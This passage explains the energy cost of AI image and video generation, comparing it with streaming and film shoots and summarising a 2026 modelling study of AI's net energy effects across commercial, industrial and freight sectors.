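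Filming also produces substantial emissions before anyone watches the result. An average commercial production emits about as much as streaming a one-minute video 10 million times, based on the IEA's estimate of 36 g of CO2 per hour of streaming. Few people commission a shoot for only a handful of viewers because it is expensive, but free generation removes that financial barrier.

Generating even a few clips a day may use as much energy as watching hours of streamed video. Soltani Nezhad (2025), a life-cycle study of streaming, puts the global average at about 833 hours of viewing per person a year, which uses 64 kWh at the IEA's hourly rate. Someone who generated two 90 Wh clips a day would use slightly more, about 66 kWh a year.

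Watching a generated clip usually replaces watching something else. Someone scrolling through a feed for half an hour uses the same phone and network whether a camera or a model made the clips, so the viewing energy stays the same and the generating energy is added to it. That addition is large compared with the electricity data centres use for streaming. Sending five seconds of video to one viewer takes about 0.005 Wh in the data centre, so making one 90 Wh clip uses as much electricity there as sending it 17,000 times. Netflix reported using 0.45 TWh in 2019 to serve 167 million subscribers. The mid-range estimate for all generated images and clips, 2 TWh a year, is more than four times as much.

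### Time and money saved

Replacing a shoot or an illustrator also saves time and money, and spending them elsewhere can use energy, an effect called indirect rebound. A client who saves $200 on an illustration will buy something else, but the illustrator has $200 less to spend. Much of the effect is therefore a transfer of spending, and whether total energy use rises depends on what each of them would have bought with the money. There seems to be no estimate of this rebound for images or video.

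Estimates for AI in general are very uncertain. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*, modelled what would happen to energy use in American workplaces, factories and freight if AI spread through them fully. For each sector, they calculated

change in energy = exposed energy × [(1 − η) × (1 + ε) − 1] + energy for new services

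where η is the energy saved per unit of output and ε is the extra activity that lower costs bring. (Here η is not the price elasticity.) The first part is a replacement term with rebound included, and the second is pure addition.

Commercial buildings come out ahead. With the middle of each range that He and colleagues used, AI saves about 15 per cent of the energy per unit of output and activity grows by about 12 per cent, so energy use falls by between 4 and 5 per cent. In freight, a saving of about 20 per cent meets a 72 per cent rise in activity, and energy use climbs by more than a third. Over all three sectors, the model gives a net rise of about 630 TWh a year, with a 90 per cent range of roughly 150 to 1,210 TWh. American data centres used 176 TWh of electricity in 2023. (The 630 TWh also includes gas, petroleum and other fuels.)

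These results depend heavily on the values of ε, and He and colleagues state that no AI-specific estimates exist for these sectors. They took their values from older research on subjects such as road transport, and assumed that industry and freight respond several times more strongly than commercial buildings. The model also doesn't treat image and video tools separately. Most of the work those tools could replace is in offices and studios, which are closest to the one sector where the model predicts a saving. However, a film crew's flights and vans would count as transport.
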